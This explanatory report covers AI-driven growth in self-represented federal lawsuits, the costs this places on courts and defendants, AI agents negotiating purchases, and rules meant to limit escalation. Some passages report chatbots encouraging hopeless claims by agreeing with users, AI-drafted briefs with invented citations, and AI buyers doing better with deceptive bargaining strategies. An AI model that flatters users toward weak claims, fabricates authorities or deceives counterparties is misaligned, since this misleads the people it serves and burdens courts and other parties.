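Americans have had the right to represent themselves in federal civil cases since 1789, but few use it. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that self-represented people took part in about 11% of these cases each year from 2005 to 2022. The figure excludes prisoners, who file under different rules.

*The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (Colbert, 2026) argues that most people who go to court without a lawyer do so because they can't afford one. But representing themselves was so hard that few people tried. A complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, must explain why a federal court can hear the case, name the law the other side broke and give enough facts to make the claim plausible. A mistake in any of these can end the case before anyone looks at the evidence.

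AI removes most of the work of finding the right law and turning a story into a document that a court will accept, though the filing fee is still $405. People can also use it to discover claims they didn't know they had. It helps much less with questioning a witness or finding an expert.

### Almost twice as many cases

Shah and Levy matched records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases to 46 million docket entries, the lines in a court's log for each motion, reply, order and hearing. Self-represented people were involved in an average of 23,210 new cases a year up to fiscal 2022. In fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, the number was 41,490, or 16.8% of all cases.

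Plaintiffs account for the whole increase. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff nearly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while the number of self-represented defendants fell. Cases with lawyers on both sides did not become less common, so most of the new plaintiffs probably wouldn't have sued otherwise, although some may have represented themselves instead of hiring a lawyer.

If AI helps mainly by saving writing, self-representation should grow mainly in cases where writing is most of the work. To test this, Shah and Levy divided 86 types of case by how often people represented themselves before AI. The types where this was common, which they call simple, include civil rights, employment discrimination and foreclosure. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple types but barely moved in complex ones such as patents and product liability. Official fill-in complaint forms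 exist for types that make up 63% of the simple cases and none of the complex ones. The test is not decisive, because anything that raised self-representation by the same proportion everywhere would also show up mainly in the simple types.

In Vermont, a type of case that Shah and Levy's method had classed as complex became formulaic. Immigration applicants tired of waiting for a decision can ask a federal judge to order the government to make one. Self-represented cases in the state, nearly all of this type, rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024, as applicants shared instructions online for drafting the request with AI. One guide recommended drafting it for free with Microsoft Copilot and paying a lawyer $150 to review it.

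### More filings in each case

Recent cases are hard to compare with old ones because many haven't finished. Shah and Levy give the example of a court where half the cases last six months and half last 18. Old cases average 12 months. Among cases that began seven months ago, only the short ones have ended, so the finished cases average six months and the court appears to be twice as fast. To avoid this error, Shah and Levy include only cases that are at least 180 days old and count only what happened in the first 180 days of each. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out anything that happens later.

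By this measure, self-represented cases produced an average of 64% more docket entries per court after late 2022 than before. By the second quarter of 2025, entries per court were 158% above the earlier average. Entries per case had grown by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies that the number of such cases per court had grown by about 87%. In complex cases, entries per case hardly changed.

Entries also rose in cases with lawyers on both sides, from 18.2 to 22.5 per case. Shah and Levy warn of an arms race but don't claim to have found one side reacting to the other. The lawyers in these cases had no self-represented opponent to react to, and may simply have written more because AI made it easier for them too.

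Lawyers still handle most cases, so the smaller rise on their side adds more docket entries in total. If the per-case averages apply to the yearly case counts, the total grew by about 43%, and roughly two-thirds of the increase came from cases without any self-represented party. This is a rough estimate because the averages come from 54 of the 94 federal district courts.

### How much of the rise is due to AI

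Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year since 2019, through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022. The share flagged rose to 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the 2026 figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 24%. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and has too few by self-represented people to show how many of them use AI.

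Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* shows why AI detectors call for caution. One detector marked anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, as AI-written, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers calibrated their own measure on filings with invented citations, which almost certainly came from AI. They still found signs of AI in more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share in San Francisco. The figures for both counties exclude debt collection cases.

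People who use AI to write complaints might have sued without it. Shah and Levy make no causal claim because everyone with an internet connection got access to the same chatbots at about the same time, so they have no group without AI to compare against, only earlier years. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that nobody has shown whether AI leads to lawsuits that would otherwise never have reached a court.

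Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to hard times and politics, rather than AI, to explain the rise in self-represented filings. Household debt has grown, and in 2025 federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of consumers and victims of discrimination cut back sharply. Self-represented filings had also been rising since 2021, before ChatGPT came out.

These explanations fit some of the data poorly. People who fall behind on debts get sued, so hardship should have increased the number of defendants without lawyers, but that number fell. The cuts at federal agencies came after the self-represented share had reached 14.5% in fiscal 2024. In a second federal database, which gives slightly higher shares, the rise between 2021 and 2022 only returned the share to its 2019 level of 14.1%, but by 2025 it was 19.9%. Hardship may still have led some people to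 sue an employer or lender, and politics may explain part of the jump in 2025. AI is probably the main cause, but its exact contribution is unknown.

### Do claimants gain?

ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a study in which self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. Shah and Levy find little sign of improvement. The table shows the outcomes of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days.

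| Outcome | Before AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| A judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| The self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| The self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

Shah and Levy read this as a sign that the new claims are about as strong as the old ones. The new claims could also be weaker but better written, with the two effects canceling out.

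*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a separate study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, looks at individual complaints. It used about 2.8 million federal filings from fiscal 2008 to 2025 and found nearly the same increase. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.3% of cases before ChatGPT and 16.9% afterwards. The share had been almost flat until ChatGPT came out, then began to climb by about three percentage points a year, without an immediate jump.

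Cohen-Sasson then scored 12,842 complaints on three features typical of AI writing: sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. Among later complaints not on official forms, 13.9% showed these signs, after subtracting the share that would have scored highly before ChatGPT. The flagged complaints cited more law, with 6.0 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 in the others. Yet among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered.

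Timing may explain part of that gap. AI use grew throughout the period, so the flagged cases are newer on average, and new cases that have already ended tend to be the ones judges dismissed early. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that unfinished cases may distort the results but, unlike Shah and Levy, doesn't give every case the same time to finish. Win rates were 6.4% for flagged cases and 8.4% for the others, but these are even weaker evidence because the first figure represents three wins in 47 judgments.

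The two studies are compatible even if the whole gap is real. Flagged complaints made up about one in six of the finished cases in this comparison. If judges dismissed them 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate would rise by 1.3 points, less than the three-point rise in Shah and Levy's table.

Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots supply legal polish, while judges want a plausible account of the facts. Chatbots also remove two obstacles that used to stop weak claims: the effort of writing and a lawyer's discouraging advice. A chatbot may even encourage a hopeless claim, because it tends to agree with its user. In *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026), a federal magistrate judge describes a plaintiff who slipped in a shop and demanded $700,000, far more than the case was worth, apparently on ChatGPT's advice. A plaintiff who believes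 such a figure will turn down a fair settlement.

But if the success rate stays constant while the number of cases grows, more cases succeed. In Shah and Levy's data, settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900 by mid-2025, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500. For every additional settlement, judges dismissed about 2.5 additional cases. Whether the additional settlements justify the additional dismissals depends on why the defendants settled. Some presumably paid for a real wrong and others paid to be rid of the case, but the records don't show the reason for each settlement.

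The share of self-represented plaintiffs who got the filing fee waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, so the new plaintiffs are not mainly the very poor. The number with a waiver still rose by about 30%, because the total number of self-represented plaintiffs grew by more than half. Newcomers also seem to be common, since 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who hadn't appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others.

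Nan Zhong, a software manager who speaks English as a second language, is the kind of claimant supporters of AI have in mind. He told Law360 Pulse that he approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before suing four universities for rejecting his son, and none took the case. With AI, he has partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. In the same article, a defence lawyer describes a woman who filed five or six very long amended complaints, probably with AI, until the court threw out her case. He thought a lawyer would have won her some money.

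These outcomes all come from cases that began with chatbots from 2025 or earlier. Better models may find the facts that matter or warn users against weak claims, which could change the success rate.

### The defendant's bill

A defendant can't ignore a lawsuit, even a weak one. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, quotes Kristin White, who represents employers, as saying that AI-drafted lawsuits can cost 10–15% more to defend than a typical employment claim. The plaintiffs make larger demands, file more motions and fight harder over discovery. Another defence lawyer reported getting replies to her filings within an hour. Both accounts come from lawyers who earn money from such cases, and no one has measured the cost across many firms.

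The new cases that AI makes possible may matter more than the increase in cost per case. A former employee with a 5% chance of winning $50,000 has a claim worth $2,500 on average. If pursuing it alone takes time worth $5,000, the employer can ignore any threat to sue. If AI cuts the employee's cost to $500, the threat becomes credible. If the employer's defence would cost $20,000 and the two sides split the difference, as in the earlier discovery examples, they settle for $12,250.

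Another employee has an 80% chance of winning $5,000 in unpaid wages, so the claim is worth $4,000 on average. It too was not worth bringing when that took $5,000 of effort, but it is now that AI has cut the effort to $500. By the same arithmetic, it settles for $13,750. AI has made both a good claim and a bad one worth bringing, and they settle for almost the same amount because the employer's legal costs affect the settlement more than the merits do. Many employers refuse to settle such cases to avoid attracting more, and the high dismissal rate suggests that refusing often costs them little.

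Defendants rarely recover what they spend. In one case Strom describes, the law firm Arnold & Porter asked for more than $210,000 for answering a plaintiff's duplicate motions and invented citations, and the judge awarded about $66,000. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) reports that a school district sought $7,000 from a wrestling coach over a motion that cited fictitious cases, and the judge fined him $500.

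Defendants can reduce their legal costs by using AI themselves. The extra docket entries in cases between lawyers are consistent with that, but nobody has measured how much defendants save when they answer a self-represented opponent. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits* advise companies to assess each claim early and consistently. This would help mainly by showing companies which claims to settle.

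Shah and Levy worry most about federal agencies, which face many of these suits and can't easily hire more lawyers. They assume that AI hasn't made it cheaper for agencies to respond. That assumption may already be out of date, since Strom reports that a federal prosecutor in North Carolina said he was resigning over invented quotations in an AI-produced brief.

### Judges as the third party

Congress sets the number of federal judges and last increased it substantially in 1990. Judges can't turn away cases for lack of time, and they must read filings from people without lawyers generously, looking for a valid claim behind the mistakes. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports a similar concern from an appeal judge in British Columbia.

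The courts have not slowed down yet. The share of self-represented cases that end within 180 days is about what it was before the pandemic. The additional early dismissals average about 14 per quarter in each of the 94 district courts, which is noticeable but not overwhelming. Shah and Levy still expect trouble if the trend continues.

Courts may have coped partly because AI-written pages are easier to read. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, told Kim that she gets through motions drafted by AI faster than those that litigants write themselves, some of which used to be handwritten and barely legible. She also finds that people who have rehearsed with a chatbot answer her questions more confidently. Ten times as many pages from these litigants should therefore take a judge less than ten times as long.

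Even when an AI-drafted filing is well written, a judge has to check whether the cases it cites exist. By December 2025, courts around the world had written an estimated 712 decisions about invented material, roughly 90% of them that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Software may take over some of this checking. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that AI models are getting better at it but still make mistakes.

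Judges have been slower than litigants to use AI. Shah and Levy say current guidance forbids federal judges to draft opinions with it. Saxena's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (2026) reports that over 60% of federal judges have tried AI, but a survey cited in Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) found that only about 22% of judges use it every week. Wider use could let judges process more cases, though litigants who want a person to hear them may object to AI reading their filings.

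The pressure is probably greater in state courts, which handle over 90% of American civil cases, usually charge lower fees and have simpler rules. Companies produce some of the extra paperwork there. Georgetown Law cites evidence that debt collectors use AI to file lawsuits in bulk, and many collectors win by default because the debtor never replies. A chatbot that helps the debtor answer would add to the court's work, but it would also make the collector prove that the debt exists.

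### Comments and complaints to public agencies

Public agencies face a similar problem. Before a US agency issues a new rule, it normally has to invite public comments and respond to the significant points. Campaign groups have long asked supporters to send identical letters, which an agency can easily group and answer once. A language model can word each letter differently, so the agency has to work out that 10,000 letters make the same argument.

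An agency can also use a language model to sort comments by meaning instead of wording. Both sides would then be spending money on software, the senders to reword one argument many times and the agency to detect the repetition. Sending more comments should make little difference, because agencies are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count them. But if staff stop reading the comments, they may miss the one in which a nurse or an engineer explains why the rule won't work, unless the software flags it as different.

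Individual complaints are harder to group, since each may need its own investigation. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that public bodies in Britain are struggling with an "AI clog" of complaints. Unlike a court, an agency can change its form to ask for a few specific facts, which would remove much of the advantage of writing at length.

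## Bargaining and shopping: AI agents for buyers and sellers

Unlike a defendant in a lawsuit, a buyer or a seller can walk away. They make a deal only if both expect to gain, so they have a shared interest as well as a conflict. In 2025 and 2026, people and companies began to shop and bargain through AI agents, sometimes with an agent on each side. These programs can search, exchange messages and pay without a person approving each step.

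Suppose a woman will sell her bicycle for 80 or more and a man will pay up to 120. At any price in between, their gains add up to 40. A price of 100 gives each of them 20. If her agent pushes the price to 106, she gains 26 and he gains 14, so the better agent has only moved 6 from him to her. If the agents fail to agree, the buyer and seller together lose the whole 40.

An agent can also accept a price its owner would have refused. If the bicycle sells for 75, the woman loses 5 and the man gains 45, so their combined gain is still 40. But if the bicycle were worth only 70 to him, a sale at 75 would leave each of them 5 worse off.

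### A market run by agents

In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let AI agents trade their belongings for a week in an experiment described in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees actually exchanged the goods.

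The researchers also ran three simulated versions of the market with the same people and items, making four in total. In two of the four, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the company's smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead. For the same item, Opus sold for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought for $2.45 less. The median item cost $12. One seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

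The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 effect for the same item, so the items in the two groups probably differed too. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. This doesn't prove that better agents create more worthwhile trades, since Opus agents may have bought items that Haiku agents would otherwise have bought.

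People hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues for small sums, and people selling a car might look more closely.

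### Identical agents, different prices

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 simulated negotiations. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The models reached a deal 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the best possible joint gain, not counting any cost of delay.

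However, they took about three rounds, while theory predicted 1.25. Liang and Xu set a penalty for each extra round, so the delay used up 21–34% of the best possible gain. They treat this penalty as a stress test, because a round between two programs may take only seconds.

The split depended on which company made the models, even when both sides used the same one. The table applies the average shares to the bicycle.

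| Maker of the model on both sides | Buyer's share of the gain | Price | Buyer gains | Seller gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% | 104 | 16 | 24 |
| Google | 50% | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Alibaba | 70% | 92 | 28 | 12 |

The more capable model did better within a single company's range. When GPT-5.2 was selling, a buyer's share of the gain fell from 37.9% to 35.2%, or about 1 out of the 40, if it switched from GPT-5.2 to the weaker GPT-5-mini. Across companies, capability predicted results poorly. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the other companies' strongest models. Anthropic compared only its own models, so its result doesn't show that the most capable agent always gets the best price.

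Weak models made a more serious mistake. In 19.2% of their negotiations, one side accepted a contract that lost it money, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the strongest. A simple software check of each contract before signing could prevent these losses.

The split depended most on how patient the instructions told each agent to be, which accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment could explain. A company and its opponent can both change such instructions for free. In *Project Deal*, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Those instructions were about manner, while Liang and Xu gave their agents a number for how much they would lose by waiting and told both sides what it was.

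### Opening offers, labels and overruled advice

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that agents worked out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use it to get better terms. The final deal depended heavily on the opening offers. This fits an example from *Project Deal*, in which Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several agents bid for it, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and got $35. If owners learn that opening offers matter, sellers' agents may start asking 160 for the bicycle and buyers' agents offering 40. The advantage would cancel out, but more negotiations could fail.

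In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), which used older models such as GPT-4o, AI buyers generally bargained better when they could use a deceptive strategy, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose by 10.6 percentage points.

AI can also increase the joint gain if people let it act for them. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three. An AI could advise them, coach them or act for them as a delegate. Joint gains rose significantly only when people could delegate to the AI, because those with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored its proposals. Yet 44% preferred the adviser and only 19% the delegate.

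People may also treat an agent worse than they would treat its owner. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled as human offered an average of 3.3 points to partners also labelled as human and 2.4 to partners labelled as AI. The gap was similar when the AI was labelled as a delegate. An owner therefore has a reason to hide that an agent is bargaining for them.

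### Cheaper search and crowded markets

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents could make many more deals worthwhile. Suppose the woman and the man would each have to spend time worth 25 to find each other and haggle. Neither would do that to gain 20, so the bicycle would stay in her garage. If each has an agent do the work for 1, they gain 38 between them. Neither side takes this money from the other, so the gain remains when both have agents.

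Agents can also start negotiating earlier and continue longer than people would. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental. They expect agents to help most where companies profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing the wrong phone contract, because an agent can compare every contract with the customer's actual use.

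But if enquiries take no effort, the man's agent can ask 500 sellers for a price, and so can everybody else's. Each seller then has to answer hundreds of enquiries from people who will buy elsewhere. Employers already face this congestion with job applications, and sellers have the same reason to buy software to deal with it.

Prices may also become harder to compare. Large price differences between shops remained after the internet arrived, although many economists had expected it to push all shops towards the same price. The differences remained partly because shops found ways to hide what they charge. A shop can list a bicycle at 95 and add a fee of 15 at the checkout. An agent can go through every checkout and compare the totals, so the shop may instead design its pages to mislead agents. Shahidi and colleagues note that companies have already begun to write web pages for language models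 to read.

An agent also has information about its owner that could help a seller. If the man's agent reveals that he would pay 120, the seller can ask for 119 and leave him a gain of 1. The sale still goes ahead, so this is a transfer from the man to the seller. An agent may therefore do best to keep some of its owner's preferences secret, although the seller could use them to offer the owner something more suitable.

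How well a shopping agent serves a customer depends largely on who provides it. Shahidi and colleagues compare a platform's own agent to rented bowling shoes. Such an agent is easy to use and works well on that platform, but it may steer customers towards what the platform wants to sell. An agent that customers bring themselves can compare several shops, if those shops allow it access.

### Shops decide whether to let agents in

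Agents still do little of the buying. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, reports that agents placed about one order in 6,150, although over half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy. In *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the chief executive of Accenture Song, a marketing company, says that agents made less than 1% of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday but could reach 10% in 2027.

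Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts 197 times as many agent orders in the last days of November as in the 2025 season. Forter sells fraud protection to shops and counts only orders on its own network. Just over half of the agent orders came from Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September. Muse uses a shop's website as a person would, without a special connection from the shop. Agents that work this way placed 80% of agent orders in the week before Cyber Monday, up from 15% in early September.

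Agent visits may be growing faster than agent purchases. Angelo (2026) reports in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* that the security company Cheq recorded a 100-fold rise in agent traffic in the 45 days after Muse and a rival, Instinct, came out. On Forter's network, agent orders grew 16-fold over about 90 days. The two companies monitor different websites, so the figures only hint that agents look at many more pages than they buy from.

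Amazon has tried to keep other companies' agents out. It sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user, and won a temporary ban in March 2026, which a federal appeals court lifted on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the assistant sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. The court reasoned that because the assistant is a tool, the user is accessing Amazon's website, so Perplexity probably hasn't broken the law against hacking. Amazon can still set rules for its site in its terms of service.

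Amazon says AI shopping agents create security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon objects because agents don't see its ads, according to InternetUA's *Компанія Amazon програла у суді справу про заборону інструментів ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Both reasons could be real, since agents that ignore ads threaten Amazon's large advertising income.

On 20 September, Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, citing concerns about security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, welcomed Muse, according to Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*. An agent that compares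 prices may send customers to small shops and away from Amazon.

Little public evidence so far shows that shops charge agents different prices than people. In Forter's data, the average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases, but this gap may reflect what agents buy, which includes travel, where their average order is $509. To find out, researchers would need to have an agent and a person ask the same shop for the same product at the same time.

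Large companies also use agents to negotiate with suppliers. Liang and Xu report that Walmart does so for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, where it wouldn't pay to have a person negotiate each one.

### An agent nobody uses

Someone also has to set the rules for bargaining between agents, such as whether they can send messages or only numbers, and whether there is a deadline. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) shows that releasing a new AI model can change those rules in one side's favour, even if nobody uses the model.

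In one example, Alice and Bob have to divide a sum of money. Each picks one of four models, A to D, to do the bargaining. A regulator wants the most equal split, so it works out which models Alice and Bob would pick under each possible set of rules and how much money each person would get. It chooses rule set 4, which gives Alice 0.49 of the sum and Bob 0.50, for a fairness score of 1.00.

Alice then releases a fifth model, E, which Bob can use too. Under rule set 4, Alice would now pick E, and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rule set 8, under which neither of them picks E and fairness is 0.990. Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob gets 0.46. If they were dividing 40, Alice's share would rise from 19.6 to 20.8 and Bob's would fall from 20 to 18.4.

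The trick works because Alice would use E if the rules stayed the same. The regulator makes the best choice it has left, which leaves Bob worse off. Refusing to change the rules after a release is also risky, since it made the outcome worse by the regulator's own measure in about 40% of the simulated cases.

Shapira and colleagues simulated more than 50,000 such situations, using records of how 13 models bargain, trade and persuade. In about a third of the cases where a new model helped one side and hurt the other, neither side used it. But the researchers added the new models themselves, so the simulations show how often the opportunity arises and aren't evidence that any company has tried to exploit it. In the example, the regulator also has to predict fairness to within about 1% and act on that prediction. An online marketplace that constantly tests its rules might do this, but legislators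 rarely do.

### Whether better agents cancel out

*Project Deal* estimates that an item's price rises by $2.68 if the seller switches from Haiku to Opus. If the buyer then switches too, the price falls by $2.45, leaving it only 23 cents above where it started. This rough calculation assumes that the two effects add up, and the uncertainty in each is much larger than 23 cents.

The average participant took part in about 5.4 deals, so having Opus instead of Haiku was worth roughly $14 in better prices. If the upgrade cost $10, each person would have a reason to buy it. Once everyone had it, prices would return almost to where they started and everyone would be $10 poorer, as in the example of the hospital and the insurer.

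Replacing human haggling with AI agents saves time. If a buyer and a seller would each gain 20 from a sale at 100 but each spend time worth 5 on haggling, they end up with 15 each. With equally good agents that cost 1 each and agree on the same price, they end up with 19 each. The time saved is a real gain, although the price may change, since two identical agents can favour buyers or sellers.

That gain could disappear if more computing power bought better terms. Shahidi and colleagues expect that people might then pay a lot for agents in high-stakes deals. Under the contest formula, two equal sides competing over 40 would each spend 10, twice what haggling used to cost them.

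When only one side has a good agent, the other side may never catch up, because it may not know it is losing. The insurer in the earlier example bought its own tool because it could see that it was losing, but the people with Haiku couldn't see that they were. Someone who sells one bicycle has no way to find out what a better agent would have got for it, while a company that makes thousands of purchases can compare agents and switch to the best one. Unequal access is therefore likely to move money from people who trade occasionally to companies that trade all the time.

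## Rules introduced to limit escalation

Exchanges, research funders and courts have tried to stop contests from getting more expensive. In the first example, the hospital and the insurer dispute a payment of 100. With AI, a page of argument costs each of them 0.1, so each writes 250 pages and spends 25. A regulator could limit the number of pages or charge for each one.

A cap of 25 pages per side cuts each side's spending to 2.5. A fee of 0.9 per page reduces the number of pages just as much, because it raises the total cost of a page to 1, and each side then chooses to write 25 pages. Each side still pays 25, of which 2.5 covers the work and 22.5 goes to whoever collects the fee.

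| For each side | No rule | Cap of 25 pages | Fee of 0.9 per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages written | 250 | 25 | 25 |
| Resources used | 25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fee paid | 0 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Expected gain | 25 | 47.5 | 25 |

Under either the cap or the fee, the person who decides the dispute reads 50 pages instead of 500. Both sides prefer the cap, but the fee raises 45, which could pay for the reading.

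A filing fee discourages long documents only if it rises with the number of pages. The fee for opening a US federal lawsuit is the same however long the complaint is, so it may deter some lawsuits but doesn't give anyone a reason to write a shorter complaint.

Per-page fees are hardest on people who have time but little money. A patient who writes her own appeal with a free chatbot could match the insurer's 250 pages. If she has only 4.50 in cash, a fee of 0.9 per page limits her to five pages. The insurer's best response is about 17 pages, and her chance of winning falls from 50% to 22%. Courts can avoid this by waiving fees for people who can't afford them. A page limit helps her because it stops a richer opponent from writing more than she can.

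Limits on the number of applications can hurt newcomers more than established researchers. A researcher who wins a grant with one application in five seldom needs many attempts, but one who wins with one in 30 may need every attempt the rules allow.

### Removing the reward for speed

An exchange can also change what traders must do to win. In the frequent batch auctions that Budish and colleagues proposed, all orders in a batch trade at a single price.

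In the earlier trading example, a price rise in Chicago left a market maker in New York offering 1,000 units for $90 less than they were worth. With an auction every tenth of a second, the market maker would usually have time to withdraw the offer. If it didn't, the nine other firms would have to outbid each other, which would push the price up until little of the $90 was left. A firm 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news arrived in time for its order to make the auction but too late for theirs, which would happen about once in 10,000 times.

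The best evidence on batch auctions comes from Taiwan's stock exchange, which held one every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares 100 large Taiwanese companies with Korean ones before and after that date. After the switch, market makers in Taiwan lost more to faster or better-informed traders. Trading costs rose for the busiest shares and stayed about the same for the less active ones.

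Trading volume also rose. Exchanges earn money on volume, which Indriawan and colleagues think helps explain why so few of them want batch auctions.

Other sources assess the switch differently. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports lower spreads and more shares on offer after the switch, though the company is a leading high-speed trader. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) cites newer research finding that shares of small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade, but individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

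The switch also coincided with the start of the pandemic, and prices can get much more out of date in five seconds than in a tenth of a second. Trading records cannot show whether the auctions had limited firms' spending on speed.

European exchanges run batch auctions alongside continuous trading. When regulators reviewed these auctions in 2019, 99.9% of the orders took their price from another market, according to Aldridge. Traders who use the auctions may avoid the arms race, but it continues in the markets that set the price.

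Some exchanges have tried speed bumps, which are short, deliberate delays. The American exchange IEX holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds. A delay that is the same for everyone doesn't change who arrives first, so it shouldn't make speed less valuable.

In *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, Khapko and Zoican (2019) tested whether speed bumps, which delay orders, reduce spending on speed. In their experiment, 56 students in Toronto raced in groups of three for a prize of 100 coins, which a computerised market maker could cancel before any of them reached it. Each round, the students received 10 or 20 coins, which they could keep or spend on speed. Without a speed bump, they spent 75% of the money on speed. Delaying everyone equally made no difference. When the delay applied to the students but not to the market maker, spending fell by 20%. It didn't fall further because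 the students were still racing each other.

IEX's system is closer to the second kind than its equal delay suggests. Its software detects when prices on different exchanges no longer match and updates the prices of orders on IEX, often before the racing orders get through the delay, according to the court ruling in Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel’s Petition Against IEX Options*. Citadel Securities tried to stop IEX from extending the system to options but lost in May 2026, and IEX planned to open the new exchange later that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026).

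### Caps on applications and papers

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, found that AI had enabled individual researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Since 25 September 2025, it has accepted no more than six applications a year from each lead researcher. NIH (2025) expected the limit to affect relatively few people.

Applications still reached a record. In September, NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reported more than 35,000 for the January 2027 funding round, with some deadlines still to come. The previous record was 33,640, for the May 2026 round. Without the limit, the number might have been higher.

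NIH has coped partly by giving applications less attention. Three reviewers still assess each application in writing, but most review meetings now discuss only 30–35% of them instead of about half. For 35,000 applications, that is around 11,000 discussed instead of 17,500.

Researchers can also get around the limit. It counts only applications on which a researcher is a lead investigator, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026), so a laboratory with three senior researchers can submit 18 a year if they take turns as lead. NIH has proposed limiting how many grants one researcher can hold at once. In NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026), respondents warned that researchers could make a colleague the formal lead while keeping control of the project, or ask for larger grants.

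On 1 October 2026, a similar limit took effect at arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers shared before peer review). Each person can submit up to two papers a month and have up to three active at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a "stopgap". Researchers submitted 40,363 papers in September, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and these generated nearly 9,000 support requests.

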